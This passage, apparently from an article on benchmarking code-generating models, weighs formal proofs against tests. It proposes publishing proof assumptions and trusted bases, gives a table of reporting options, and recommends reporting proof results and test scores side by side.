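Another reason to keep tests, according to Keles, is that people can check their results. A failed test comes with an input and an output that anyone can look at. To judge a proof, a reader has to understand the specification and everything it assumes.

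Anyone who publishes a proof-based score should also publish the assumptions behind it. The Ethereum Foundation has done this for one claim about a virtual machine called SP1. Its page lists what the proofs assume, including that Lean's core, the translation from the official RISC-V specification and certain lookup tables are correct. It also records which company was responsible for proving which instructions. A coding benchmark could use the same format for each task.

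| Position | What the benchmark would publish | What the scores would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs replace tests | Share of tasks with a proved program, the specifications, the trusted base, and the limits on time and attempts | Correct programs without a proof, and faults in the specifications |
| Narrow proofs, with tests for the rest | Pass rate, and the share of programs proved not to crash | Wrong outputs on untested inputs |
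| Both side by side | Number of programs with each combination of test and proof results, plus the specifications and the trusted base | Faults shared by the tests and the specification |

The evidence favours reporting both proof results and test scores when a task has a formal specification and the model can write proofs. Accepting only proved programs would discard many correct ones and would not reveal a faulty specification. Tests are also insufficient on their own because they leave nearly all inputs unchecked. Preparing both takes more work, but HumanEval, APPS and many contest problems already have tests, and projects such as CLEVER and VeriContest have written specifications for hundreds of these problems. Small models and base models can't yet produce many proofs, so the test score would still be the only usable one for them.
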